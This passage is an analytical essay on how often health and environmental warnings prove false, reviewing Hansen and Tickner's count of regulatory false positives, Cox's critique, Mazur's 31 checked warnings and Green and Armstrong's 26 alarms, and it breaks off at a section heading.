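The mistake soon became clear, because swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. According to *The Swine Flu Program* (Ahart, 1977), GAO testimony to a congressional committee, the CDC had reported spending about $103 million. State and local agencies spent an estimated $24 million more. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation, in addition to its legal costs. GAO's *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977) adds that the overrun had drawn money away from school immunisation and venereal disease control.

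Scholars still disagree about the decision. Hansen and Tickner think it was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight. Neustadt and Fineberg were harsher in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review that the next health secretary commissioned. They blamed "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meagre evidence" and a premature commitment "to deciding more than had to be decided". The second criticism is more damaging. The risk justified making a vaccine, but officials could have postponed the decision to inject it, and nobody would then have suffered side effects from a vaccine against a virus that had disappeared. It is much less clear whether they could have distributed the vaccine fast enough if the virus had spread.

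### Saccharin, food irradiation and corn blight

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the artificial sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Regulators commonly use animal tests to find carcinogens before people fall ill, and nobody could have known then that rats would prove to be the only species affected. Later research indicated that saccharin causes tumours in rats by a mechanism that appears irrelevant in humans. Most scientists now agree that it does not have the same effect in people, though a few dissent, and the label is no longer compulsory. According to Hansen and Tickner, the label identified saccharin as a cause of cancer in laboratory animals. That was true, so it misled consumers only if they inferred a danger to themselves, as most people would.

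Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. The United States allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found harmful effects in animals that had eaten irradiated food, such as fewer surviving offspring. Hansen and Tickner call that decision "completely reasonable" on the evidence of the time. In 1981 a WHO review concluded that food irradiated up to a certain dose was safe to eat. The FDA then reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found only five that met 1980 standards and could support a finding of safety on their own. It allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and many other foods later.

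The delay had a modest cost. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. But shoppers have been reluctant to buy irradiated food even where it is legal, and better hygiene can prevent many of the same infections.

Hansen and Tickner counted irradiation as a false positive only for the health of consumers, because they could not rule out dangers to workers or an increased threat of terrorism. This seems inconsistent with their treatment of nuclear power, where they faulted the critics for considering only some of the risks. By the same reasoning, they could have put irradiation in the category of risks defined too narrowly, which would have left three false positives.

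Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize, devastated the American crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and decided in 1971 that farmers should plant more maize to make up for the losses. The blight did return but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Hansen and Tickner could not analyse this case fully because so little has been written about it. It also fits their definition poorly, since the hazard existed and officials overestimated its size.

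Only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a technology. In the other two cases the government was responding to natural diseases, and the "regulatory measure" was a vaccine in one and a larger crop in the other. The list therefore has just two confirmed examples of a government restricting a harmless product, which is what critics of the precautionary principle usually complain about.

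### Why so few

Hansen and Tickner were surprised to find only four real false alarms, given how much critics had written about over-regulation. They admit that their sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number. The risk analyst L. A. Cox had already disputed the classification in 2007. Hansen and Tickner are still confident that such cases are rare in the literature, and they suggest several reasons.

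One explanation is that some companies and think tanks complain of over-regulation as a deliberate tactic. Leaked documents and other sources show that regulated firms have recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to deny any hazard linked to their products, real or not. If this is common, critics' books will contain many bad examples. It may plausibly explain some of the 88 cases, though Hansen and Tickner do not trace any of them to such a campaign.

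The paper's other explanations concern regulation. Scientists would rather miss an effect than report one that isn't there, and people with a stake in a technology often carry out the risk assessments. An agency that acknowledges a harm must then act on it, often against economic interests and with the affected industry ready to challenge it. American courts and requirements for cost-benefit analysis slow new rules further, and the process has become more rigid since the 1970s. Regulators therefore seldom act on thin evidence, so they raise few false alarms.

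These explanations are convincing, but they undermine the conclusion that Hansen and Tickner draw from the count. Hansen and Tickner write that "fear of false positives is misplaced" and should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. Hansen and colleagues had also concluded in 2007 that this fear was not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future. But the critics claimed that governments would make many more mistakes if they applied the principle widely. The regulators in the count mostly waited for strong evidence, so their low number of mistakes is weak evidence of how many they would make if they acted on less.

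### The missing count of missed hazards

Hansen and Tickner also write that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". They had counted false positives by collecting accusations and applying a strict test to each, but nobody had counted missed hazards that way. The histories in *Late lessons from early warnings* were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate the number of missed hazards, just as a critic's favourite scares can't be used to estimate the number of needless rules.

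A fair comparison would start with books by environmental campaigners and list every hazard that governments had allegedly neglected. A reviewer would then check whether authorities really had failed to act, and whether later evidence showed the harm with at least 67% confidence. Many of these allegations would probably remain undecided too. Missed hazards likely still outnumber false positives by a wide margin, given regulators' reluctance to act, but there is no comparable count of them to set against the four confirmed false positives.

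The harms are just as hard to compare. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives may do less lasting damage because authorities can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, where the error was plain within a year, but not of food irradiation, where 15 years passed between the withdrawal of permission for irradiated bacon and the approval of irradiated spices. Hansen and Tickner also credit the four mistakes with useful side effects, including a national disease surveillance system after 1976 and much research on Guillain-Barré syndrome. Those gains were real, but governments could have paid for both without vaccinating 40 million people.

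## Objections to the count of four, and a recount

The figure of four depends on how Hansen and colleagues sorted the other 84 accusations, which the risk analyst Cox (2007) challenged within months in *Regulatory False Positives*. He called it "an excellent idea" to test how often precaution leads regulators to treat harmless things as dangerous, but he thought the test was badly done because its criteria let very uncertain risks count as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm.

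### Six bad reasons for calling a risk real

Cox listed six reasons that he thought should not have been enough:

- a company had contaminated its own product;
- nobody knew of a level of exposure below which the substance was harmless;
- a threat had occurred;
- regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions, which the study then treated as true values;
- children were assumed to swallow contaminated soil, which the study took as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified;
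- epidemiologists had claimed an association, sometimes an ambiguous one, which the study treated as a known cause.

The contaminated product is probably Perrier mineral water, which Hansen and Tickner list as a real risk because of benzene. Benzene causes leukaemia in heavily exposed workers. The bottles Perrier recalled in 1990 contained up to about 20 parts per billion of benzene, four times the American limit for drinking water, and the FDA saw no immediate danger to people who had drunk the water. The contamination was real, but that doesn't show it would ever have made anyone ill.

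It is a mistake to call a low dose dangerous because nobody has found a safe dose, since that treats a lack of evidence of safety as evidence of harm. The lead industry made the opposite mistake in 1925, when it took a lack of evidence of harm to mean that lead was safe.

Cautious assumptions cause trouble because their effects multiply. Suppose a regulator estimates exposure to a contaminant by assuming that a person eats more of a food than 95% of people do, and that the food is more contaminated than 95% of samples. If the two are unrelated, only one person in 400 is above both levels. The method is sensible for setting a limit that protects nearly everyone, but not for finding out whether the contaminant has hurt anybody. Matthias Greiner, of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, similarly argues in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen* (2023) that cautious assumptions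 made to fill gaps in data tend to produce overestimates and false positives.

Hansen and Tickner's 2013 criteria support part of the complaint. They require "high confidence" to class a case as a false positive, but only "hazard and exposure" to class it as a real risk, with no stated level of confidence and no minimum size of harm. A chemical that is toxic at some dose could therefore be classed as a real risk even if people are exposed to a much lower dose, and on far weaker evidence than classing it as a false positive would require. A fair test would have required the same confidence for both classifications.

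Even so, the objection weakens the count of 28 "real" risks more than the count of four false positives. A substance that nobody has shown to be harmful fits most naturally in the undecided category. Counting it as a false positive requires both evidence of safety and government action. Cox claimed only that his objection offered a "possible explanation" for the low number of false positives, which is about right.

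Greiner goes a little further and says the rate of false positives could be much higher. He treats a risk assessment as a screening test and applies the usual formula for the share of false alarms. If the test catches 99% of real risks and correctly clears 80% of harmless cases, at least about 80% of the risks assessed must be real for no more than 5% of decisions to regulate to be mistaken. If half are real, 17% of those decisions will be mistaken. These figures are hypothetical, because he doesn't estimate how accurate actual assessments are. He also presents the 88 cases as regulatory measures, but they were accusations of needless regulation, and 11 had led to no regulation. So 4 out of 88 can't be compared with the percentages from his formula.

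### The reply, and what the authors later conceded

Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. When Hansen and Tickner revisited the study in 2013, they kept the same four cases but admitted that analysts may disagree about where to draw the line between "the jury is still out" and "false positive", which evidence to review, and how much weight to give uncertainty. They added that some analysts might also count a high-profile government investigation or a public statement as official action if it caused people to take needless steps.

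Their most important concession is that deciding whether a risk is "real" can mean asking whether it crosses a threshold of acceptable risk. They wrote that this is partly a policy judgment, which takes in the economic consequences of acting or not acting. But a reviewer who weighs those consequences is no longer asking only whether the hazard existed. Two people who agree on every measurement could code the same case differently because they accept different amounts of risk.

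Hansen and Tickner answered the charge of subjectivity in two ways. First, they pointed to their openness, which was meant to let others repeat the exercise. They printed all 88 codes, though the reasons for most cases are in Hansen's 2004 thesis. Second, they said that having so many cases made them confident of the main finding. A large number of cases does help against careless mistakes, which should partly cancel out, but not against a lenient criterion for "real", because that pushes every doubtful case the same way.

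### Some entries that could go elsewhere

Monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer, is on the list as a real risk. In 1995 an expert panel reported to the FDA that some people may get mild, passing symptoms such as headache or flushing after taking three grams or more without food. A normal serving of food with added MSG contains less than half a gram. So there is a hazard, and people are exposed to MSG, but seldom at a dose that causes symptoms. Listing it as a real risk is defensible under the published criteria, but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that MSG in ordinary food had turned out to be dangerous.

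Homocysteine is harder to defend. It is an amino acid in the blood, and people with high levels of it have more heart disease, so researchers suspected that it damages arteries. B vitamins lower it, but in large trials people who took the vitamins had about as many heart attacks as people who did not, though they may have had slightly fewer strokes. High homocysteine may therefore be mostly a marker of heart disease, which would make this entry an example of the sixth reason on Cox's list.

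Recoding these two cases would still not add to the four. The FDA left MSG on the market, and no regulator restricts an amino acid that the body makes itself, so at most the two would become alarms without regulation.

That category already includes false alarms that did harm, such as the MMR scare and the one over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 while facing many lawsuits alleging birth defects. Later research did not support the allegation, but American women had no approved drug for the condition for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. The case does not add to the count because no regulator had banned the drug.

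The Dalkon Shield and Tris are also labelled "unregulated alarm", which is odd because both look like real hazards and regulators acted on both. The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device that caused severe pelvic infections and some deaths. Its maker stopped selling it in the United States in 1974, at the FDA's request. Tris was a flame retardant used in children's pyjamas. The International Agency for Research on Cancer considers it probably carcinogenic to humans. An American regulator banned children's clothes treated with it in 1977, though a court soon threw out the ban on procedural grounds.

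Hansen and Tickner argue that, even leaving aside waste and cost, stopping the construction of nuclear plants over accidents alone "might not have been irrational". They cite an official 1975 study that put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, that would mean one such accident every two and a half years or every 250 years, a range wide enough to excuse a good deal of caution. But they counted swine flu and saccharin as false positives while defending both decisions as reasonable at the time, so reasonableness should not keep nuclear power out of the count either. A much better reason to leave it out is that there was no ban.

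The list also has two entries for nuclear power, one under that name and one for Three Mile Island, and four that involve dioxin or a herbicide contaminated with it. Three of those four are coded as real and the herbicide as undecided. Second-hand smoke appears three times, coded as real for lung cancer, undecided for hearing problems and too narrowly defined for breast cancer. Splitting the claims like this is careful work, but it means that the 88 entries are not independent tests.

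### The recount

The regrouping and percentages below are simple arithmetic on the 88 codes in Hansen and Tickner's published list. They did not make these calculations themselves.

| What counts as false, and out of what | False | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed false positives, out of all accusations | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Confirmed false positives, out of cases settled as real or false | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
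| The same, with unregulated alarms counted as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Confirmed false positives and every undecided case, out of all accusations | 36 | 88 | 41% |
| All of these, leaving out trade-offs and narrowly defined risks | 47 | 75 | 63% |

The second row drops the undecided cases, since nobody can score a warning whose outcome is unknown. It also drops the cases that Hansen and Tickner rejected for other reasons. Together, these exclusions nearly triple the share. The third row comes closest to showing how often warnings are false, though it covers only scares that critics had already picked out as unfounded.

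Correcting obvious errors in individual entries also changes the third row. Moving the Dalkon Shield and Tris from the false alarms to the real risks lowers it to 13 of 43, or 30%. Moving MSG and homocysteine the other way brings it back to 15 of 43.

The last two rows are limits rather than estimates. They would be accurate estimates only if all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, but some have already proved harmful.

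### What became of some undecided cases

The warning about mobile phones has moved towards "false". In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues published a review of 63 papers, commissioned by the WHO, and concluded with moderate certainty that using a mobile phone probably does not raise the risk of brain cancer. They found no increase even among people who had used phones for ten years or more, the group about which earlier panels had been unsure. Some doubt remains, because another review for the WHO, published in 2025, found strong evidence that radio waves cause some tumours in male rats. But a finding in rats may not carry over to people, as the case of saccharin showed. If the warning is false, it would mainly be a false alarm that did not lead to regulation, since most governments only gave advice about phones, although Belgium banned the sale of phones made for young children.

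The entry on Teflon has moved towards "real". Manufacturers used a chemical called PFOA to make the coating, and in 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. The agency relied on animal experiments and on signs of cancer-related biological changes in exposed people; the direct evidence of cancer in humans, mostly of the kidney and testicles, was limited. Nearly everyone has some PFOA in their blood, so the case now meets the test of hazard and exposure. Cox could fairly object that the classification doesn't measure how much harm a given dose does. It also doesn't show that cooking with a non-stick pan is dangerous, since a finished pan gives off very little PFOA in normal use.

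Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, should probably never have been on the undecided list. The European Environment Agency treated mad cow disease as an established missed hazard in its first volume, 12 years before Hansen and Tickner recorded the link with the human disease as unsettled. The disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, far fewer than the worst projections, one of which, in 2000, allowed for as many as 136,000 deaths. The hazard was real, but anyone who presented the top of that range as the likely outcome exaggerated the danger.

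The entry called "the baby bottle scare" concerns bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the amount it considers safe to swallow each day by a factor of 20,000, and at the end of 2024 the European Union decided to ban the chemical from most materials that touch food. But Greiner's institute in Berlin rejected the authority's limit and proposed one a thousand times higher. Regulators have moved towards treating the risk as real, but the case stays undecided under the rule that a case remains open when expert bodies disagree.

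Silicone breast implants show a gap in the definition of a regulatory false positive. The FDA restricted them in 1992 because of fears that they caused diseases of the immune system, and lifted most of the restrictions in 2006 after large reviews found no good evidence that they did. Read literally, the definition makes this a false positive, because the implants probably did not pose "the risk originally suspected". But doctors have since connected implants, mainly those with a textured surface, to a rare cancer of the immune system. A reviewer could therefore file the case under false positives, because the original warning was wrong, or under risks defined too narrowly, because the implants were not harmless.

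If phones and implants are counted as false alarms, Teflon and the human form of mad cow disease are counted as real, and bisphenol A stays undecided, the share of settled cases that were false rises from 12.5% to 17% (6 of 36). With unregulated alarms included, it rises from 35% to 36% (17 of 47). These five cases are some of the best-studied of the 32 undecided ones, so the even split between false and real is weak evidence of how the more obscure cases will turn out.

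### How far the answer can move

A reviewer would have to reclassify 41 of the other 84 entries as regulatory false positives for that category to make up most of the 88 accusations. Even if every undecided case had led to regulation and proved harmless, nine more would have to come from the other categories. The critics' lists therefore seem to be a poor guide to needless regulation. Cox's objection would change that finding only if a large share of the risks classed as real were both imaginary and regulated, and his examples mostly show doubt about harm rather than proof of safety.

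The claim that false alarms are rare is much less secure. It holds only if we require that a government acted on the warning and that we have high confidence the risk was absent, and if we include undecided cases in the total. If we drop the requirement that a government acted and count only settled cases, about a third were false alarms. A better estimate would need a list of warnings that someone compiled without first deciding which were foolish.

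## Thirty-one American health warnings checked a generation later

Edward Lawless had made a list of roughly that kind in *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), a book about controversies in which news about a technology alarmed part of the American public. A generation later Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, took 31 health warnings from Lawless's collection and checked which had proved true. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he also looked for signs people could have used at the time to decide which warnings to believe. Seven of the 88 accusations in the search for regulatory false alarms came from Mazur's book, but he was equally interested in the warnings that proved true.

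### Where the 31 warnings came from

Lawless's team began with more than 200 episodes since the Second World War and picked 45 for detailed study. It meant these to be representative but followed no strict criteria. It left out routine accidents and fires, dangers at work such as mine disasters, and nearly everything to do with government security. Mazur's 31 cases date from 1948 to 1971. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), Resources for the Future's notice for a talk he gave about the book, mentions oral contraceptives, medical and other X-rays, mercury pollution, asbestos, MSG and the storage of radioactive waste.

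The list is valuable because Lawless chose controversies for the stir they had caused, while scientists were still arguing about many of them. The European Environment Agency had picked known hazards, and the critics of regulation had picked scares they thought foolish, so both selected cases by outcome. J. W. Anderson's review, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, in the magazine *Resources*, notes that the verdicts on many of Lawless's cases had changed since 1977, so Lawless can't have chosen those by their final outcome. But some outcomes were already clear in 1977, and a team looking for memorable episodes could easily have favoured proven disasters.

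Lawless could find only warnings that had reached the national press. A warning that a scientist gave only to colleagues at a conference is missing, whether it was right or wrong. Hazards that nobody warned about are missing too. Manufacturers sold ozone-depleting gases throughout these years, but the first warning came in 1974, so the list omits them. We can therefore use the list to calculate the share of publicised warnings that were false, but not the other two rates people may mean by "the false alarm rate".

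Leaving out workplace dangers probably lowered the share of warnings that proved true. Workers usually get the highest doses of a harmful substance and are often the first to fall ill, which makes the harm easier to prove.

### Deciding what was true

Mazur argues that scientists eventually reach a consensus about many alleged hazards. They now broadly agree about the damage to the ozone layer, for instance, and research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. He therefore judged each warning by what scientists learned over the next 30 years or so.

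He expected objections, because nearly every public alarm is controversial and a technology's opponents predictably rate its risks higher and its benefits lower than its supporters do. Experts can also disagree in good faith about whether a hazard exists or how bad it is, and their politics may influence them even when the question looks purely scientific. Some critics would go further and call each side's claim a social construction, as valid as its opposite, which would make the choice between them purely political. That is hard to believe about a drug that maimed thousands of children. The milder objections matter in doubtful cases, where another reviewer could easily reach a different verdict.

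Hansen and Tickner complain that people who collect false alarms, including Mazur, often don't state their criteria clearly. But Mazur gave a whole chapter to the verdicts and printed case studies at the back of the book, so readers can at least argue with him case by case.

A verdict of true or false also leaves out the size of the harm. Early birth control pills caused blood clots, but only in a small share of the women who took them. A warning that the pill would cause a wave of deaths would have been exaggerated, but could still have been counted as true.

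### Eighteen of 31

According to *Resources*, Mazur found 18 of the warnings (58%) true and 13 mistaken. If the 31 were a random sample of similar warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such warnings that are true would run from about 41% to 74% (by the Wilson method, which works well for small samples). Most such warnings could therefore be false, or nearly three-quarters could be true. Changing the verdict on one case would move the 58% figure by about three percentage points.

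The interval doesn't account for how Lawless chose his cases, though, and he didn't choose them at random. If he was twice as likely to pick a warning that would prove true as one that would prove false, then 41% of the warnings he was choosing from were true. With the opposite bias, the share was 73%. So a fairly mild bias could shift the figure about as far as chance could, and the two errors might add together.

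Mazur's share of false warnings, 42%, is fairly close to the 35% in the recount of the 88 accusations that included unregulated alarms. The similarity only weakly supports his figure, because the recount covered only scares that critics had picked, and the two sets of cases overlap.

Even a figure near the bottom of the interval would justify many precautions. If the chance of a hazard is 41%, a precaution is worth up to 41% of the loss it would prevent, though in most disputes nobody knows how large that loss would be.

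### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told the company he suspected the drug of causing severe birth defects, often missing or shortened arms and legs. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had independently begun to suspect the same thing. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany later that month, after a newspaper reported Lenz's warning. Thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

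Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had declined to approve the drug in the United States because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. A British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients added to her doubts, and she asked the American company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had meanwhile given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called investigational use. *The Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page in July 1962, and Congress tightened the drug laws that October.

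Doctors could confirm this warning unusually fast because the defects were striking and normally very rare, they appeared within nine months of the dose, and Lenz could ask the mothers what they had taken. If thalidomide had caused a slight increase in a common cancer 30 years later, the two doctors probably would not have noticed.

By the time most Americans heard of the danger, the drug had been off the West German market for more than seven months and the evidence against it was strong, so the story in the *Post* was hardly an early warning. A list drawn from the national press will include more such well-supported cases than a list of scientists' first suspicions would, so 58% may be too high for earlier warnings.

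### The cranberry scare

On 9 November 1959, less than three weeks before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, announced that some cranberries from Washington and Oregon contained traces of aminotriazole, a weedkiller that had caused thyroid tumours in rats. A reporter asked what a housewife should do if she couldn't tell where her berries came from, and Flemming replied that, to be on the safe side, she shouldn't buy them. Sales collapsed, though officials tested the crop and cleared most of it. The government later paid growers millions of dollars in compensation.

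A year earlier, Congress had barred food additives that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose, and Flemming's department treated the weedkiller the same way. Toxicologists have since found that the chemical gives rats tumours by disturbing their thyroid hormones, which requires a much larger dose than anyone could get from tainted berries. In 2001 the International Agency for Research on Cancer took this mechanism into account and moved aminotriazole from its "possibly carcinogenic" class to the one for substances whose carcinogenicity it cannot classify. The agency did not find the chemical harmless, but nobody has shown that the berries made anyone ill.

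Almost everything Flemming said was accurate. There was weedkiller on the berries, and it did cause tumours in rats. But his advice plainly encouraged people to infer that eating the berries was dangerous, and that inference proved wrong. A strict reviewer might still call the case undecided, and it is not one of the four false positives that Hansen and Tickner confirmed, even though officials did act. Mazur lists wasted money, needless fear and lost credibility for regulators among the harms of acting on a false warning, and adds that this loss of credibility makes the next risk harder to handle. The growers and the health department suffered most of these harms in 1959.

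### DDT

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson warned that DDT and other insecticides were killing wildlife and could cause cancer in people. The United States banned most uses of DDT ten years later.

Carson was right about the birds. She described robins dying after towns sprayed their elm trees, and eagles that had stopped raising young. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe reported that birds of prey had been laying eggs with thinner shells since the late 1940s. Feeding experiments then showed that a breakdown product of DDT thins the shells of several species. Known nesting pairs of bald eagles in the 48 contiguous states rose from fewer than 500 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007. Habitat protection and laws against shooting eagles also helped.

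The evidence about human cancer is much less clear. Science News' *Hyping Health Risks*, a notice of a book by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat, describes a 1993 study that linked DDT to breast cancer while women on Long Island were campaigning to find the cause of an apparent cluster of cases. A large federally funded study of Long Island women found no link in 2002. Other researchers have since found more breast cancer among women who had high exposure before puberty, a pattern that studies of adult exposure would miss. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of animal experiments. It found limited evidence in people for liver cancer, testicular cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

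The verdict on DDT therefore depends on the wording of the claim. Mazur's cases are health warnings, so the claim about harm to people should decide the verdict. A reviewer writing in 2004, two years after the Long Island study, had good reason to call the cancer claim unsupported. Ten or fifteen years later, the same reviewer would more likely have left the question open. A reviewer who counted Carson's warning about eagles would have called the DDT warning true at either date.

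### The marks of a true warning

Mazur concluded that true warnings had usually looked different from false ones from the start, most clearly in their source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. This ratio implies that fewer than half of the warnings from officials and advocates were true.

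A hypothetical split of the 31 warnings shows how much knowing a warning's source could help in judging it. Suppose scientists issued 16 of the warnings, 13 of them true, and officials or advocates issued the other 15, 5 of them true. Then 81% of the scientists' warnings were true, compared with 33% of the others. Scientists issued 13 of the 18 true warnings (72%) and 3 of the 13 false ones (23%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. A ratio of that size is useful evidence, but a strong reason to doubt a warning could still outweigh it. And if just one of the scientists' true warnings turned out false and one of the others' false warnings turned out true, the rates would be 75% and 40%, and the claim that scientists' warnings were true more than twice as often would no longer hold.

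Officials may have a worse record because a health secretary's job includes warning people when a danger is merely possible, whereas a scientist usually waits for stronger evidence before publishing a result. Like the tornado forecasters, officials could therefore raise more false alarms without exaggerating.

Mazur also found that warnings were more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation than if the news was already full of other health threats. This makes sense if journalists print weaker claims when their readers are already worried. Carson's book fits neither mark well. According to *Resources*, she had scientific training but did no research at an institution, and she wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers also remembered the false alarm over cranberries and the true one over thalidomide. Someone who applied the marks in 1962 would have discounted her warning about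 birds as heavily as her warning about cancer.

Carson's opponents did attack her on these grounds. *Scientist as Messenger*, published by SEHN, an advocacy group for environmental health, describes how chemical companies and the Department of Agriculture campaigned against her book and portrayed her as a hysterical crusader with no standing to speak for science. Robert White-Stevens, a company employee, put on a white coat to answer her on national television. Mazur's mark concerns where a warning comes from, so it doesn't support a critic just because he has better credentials. But an industry can easily use it to argue for ignoring anyone outside a laboratory.

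Warnings that sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to promote were as likely to be valid as those with routine coverage. If that holds up, a reader shouldn't dismiss a warning because someone is working hard to spread it. However, with only 31 cases, Mazur could have missed a large difference. If about half of the warnings were heavily promoted, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be roughly 35 percentage points in either direction. Even if heavily promoted warnings were true 45% of the time and the others 70%, a sample this small would often fail to show the difference.

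### Whether the marks would work on new warnings

Mazur stated his hypotheses at the start of the book, which gives some protection against finding patterns by luck. But he also compared the cases on several attributes, including the source, the biases of a warning's main sponsors and the type of news coverage, and each extra comparison increases that risk. Testing ten unrelated attributes at the usual 5% significance level gives a 40% chance that at least one will seem to matter when none does.

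The comparison may also be circular, because Mazur judged truth by the later consensus of scientists, which is shaped by the same kinds of institutions that count as good sources. If a university laboratory raises an alarm, other laboratories may be quicker to study it and, if it is real, to confirm it. A citizens' group with an equally good case might wait decades for anyone to investigate. This probably explains only part of the difference, since scientists do clear many chemicals that their colleagues had suspected, but it would make a good source look like a stronger sign of a true warning than it is.

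Nobody seems to have tested the marks on a fresh set of warnings, though it would not be very difficult. One group of readers could take press reports from, say, 1975 to 1995, with the substances' names hidden where possible, and record the source and the climate of the news. A second group, who hadn't seen those notes, could judge which hazards proved real.

Three later cases, too few to count as a test, show how the source mark might do. It works for the 1974 warning about the ozone layer, which came from two chemists at the University of California, and for the 1976 swine flu alarm, which came from government officials. It fails badly for the MMR vaccine scare, which began with a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by doctors at a London teaching hospital. The paper passed for ordinary research at the time, and investigators found only later that its lead author had misreported the cases and hidden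 a financial interest. This failure matters because a mark is useful only if people can read it before the outcome is known.

A study of only successful warnings can't show how to tell them from false ones. In *Warnings* (2017) the former American officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy examine seven disasters that experts had predicted in vain, and propose a way of recognising such experts in advance. One prediction concerned the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger who picks shares for a living, objected that thousands of people of similar competence warn about particular companies, some of them to manipulate the market. He ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. Clarke and Eddy can't answer that objection with seven successes. Mazur could at least compare his 18 true warnings with 13 false ones,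 and his results suggest that true warnings are easier to tell from false ones when they come from scientific institutions and concern health than when they are tips about banks.

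## Twenty-six environmental alarms, none judged accurate

Mazur judged 18 of his 31 warnings true. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong found no true warnings among 26 past alarms that they thought resembled the one over global warming. Green was a forecasting researcher at the University of South Australia, and Armstrong was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who had founded two forecasting journals. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished manuscript, reports that governments acted on 23 of the alarms and that the action did harm in 20 cases. *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) repeats these totals and adds a short verdict on each alarm.

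Chance can't explain the gap between 18 of 31 and none of 26. If the 26 were a random sample of similar alarms, the accurate share of all such alarms would probably be below 13%. The same method gives 41% to 74% for Mazur's cases. The reviewers must have collected different kinds of warning or scored them by different standards.

### From 71 nominations to one forecast

The method, called structured analogies, requires forecasters to collect and score many precedents before drawing a conclusion, so that they don't just pick one that suits them.

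Green and Armstrong began by searching the literature and asking experts with different views to nominate cases, which produced 71 candidates. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes their question in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*. The question described the warnings about carbon dioxide, then asked about other cases of "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm" that people could avert only at considerable cost.

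They then screened the candidates, keeping alarms whose outcome they thought was known and that met three criteria:

- the alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe arising from the effects of human activity on the physical environment;
- experts, politicians and the media endorsed it;
- it came with calls for strong action.

The two men independently scored the 26 alarms that passed, according to *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, testimony by Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) to a committee of the US Congress. For accuracy, they gave a forecast +1 if it was right, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if the effect was the opposite of the forecast. They also rated whether government policies had done more good than harm.

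The last step is to forecast the new case with a mechanical rule chosen in advance, such as predicting the most common outcome among the old cases. Because no alarm scored +1, almost any rule would have given the same answer. Green and Armstrong concluded that the climate alarm was another false one, that it would fade, and that policies based on it would do harm.

They had earlier tested the method on disputes between people, such as one over protesters occupying a public building and another over access to water, and it had been more accurate than experts' unaided guesses. How people behaved in past disputes is plausibly a good guide to how they will behave in a new one. But a mistaken forecast of a timber shortage in 1865 is not evidence about how carbon dioxide affects the atmosphere. At most it is evidence about how far to trust experts who predict disaster, and its value for that purpose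 depends on whether the 26 alarms are a fair sample of such predictions.

### Did the screening favour failed alarms?

Green and Armstrong made some effort to avoid a biased list. They posted public appeals for cases and wrote especially to researchers who believed in the climate alarm. Failure isn't among their criteria. But they required endorsement by politicians and the media, which excludes correct warnings that nobody in power took up, the kind the European Environment Agency collected. Green and Armstrong start the asbestos alarm in 1939 and the ozone alarm in 1985, 41 and 11 years after the first credible warnings in the agency's collection.

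They also applied the criteria loosely. The list includes eugenics, the fear that "inferior" people would outbreed the rest, which has little to do with the physical environment. It includes phone masts, though they describe only community activists raising the alarm, and the global cooling scare of the 1970s, which few climate scientists endorsed. Thomas Peterson and colleagues later counted seven papers from 1965 to 1979 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming. Three of the 26 entries are versions of one idea, that population growth would bring famine.

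Each of these choices added a failed forecast to the list. But the screening also let through the alarms over asbestos, leaded petrol and the ozone layer, so the score of zero must have come from how the alarms were scored.

According to a draft abstract reproduced in Hockey Schtick's *Paper* (2010), a post on a climate-sceptic blog, the findings "appear to be insensitive to which analogies are included". This is trivially true, because leaving cases out changes nothing if every case is scored as a failure. A useful check would have been to have other people score the same cases, or to add some of the 45 rejected ones.

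### Gelman's check of two entries

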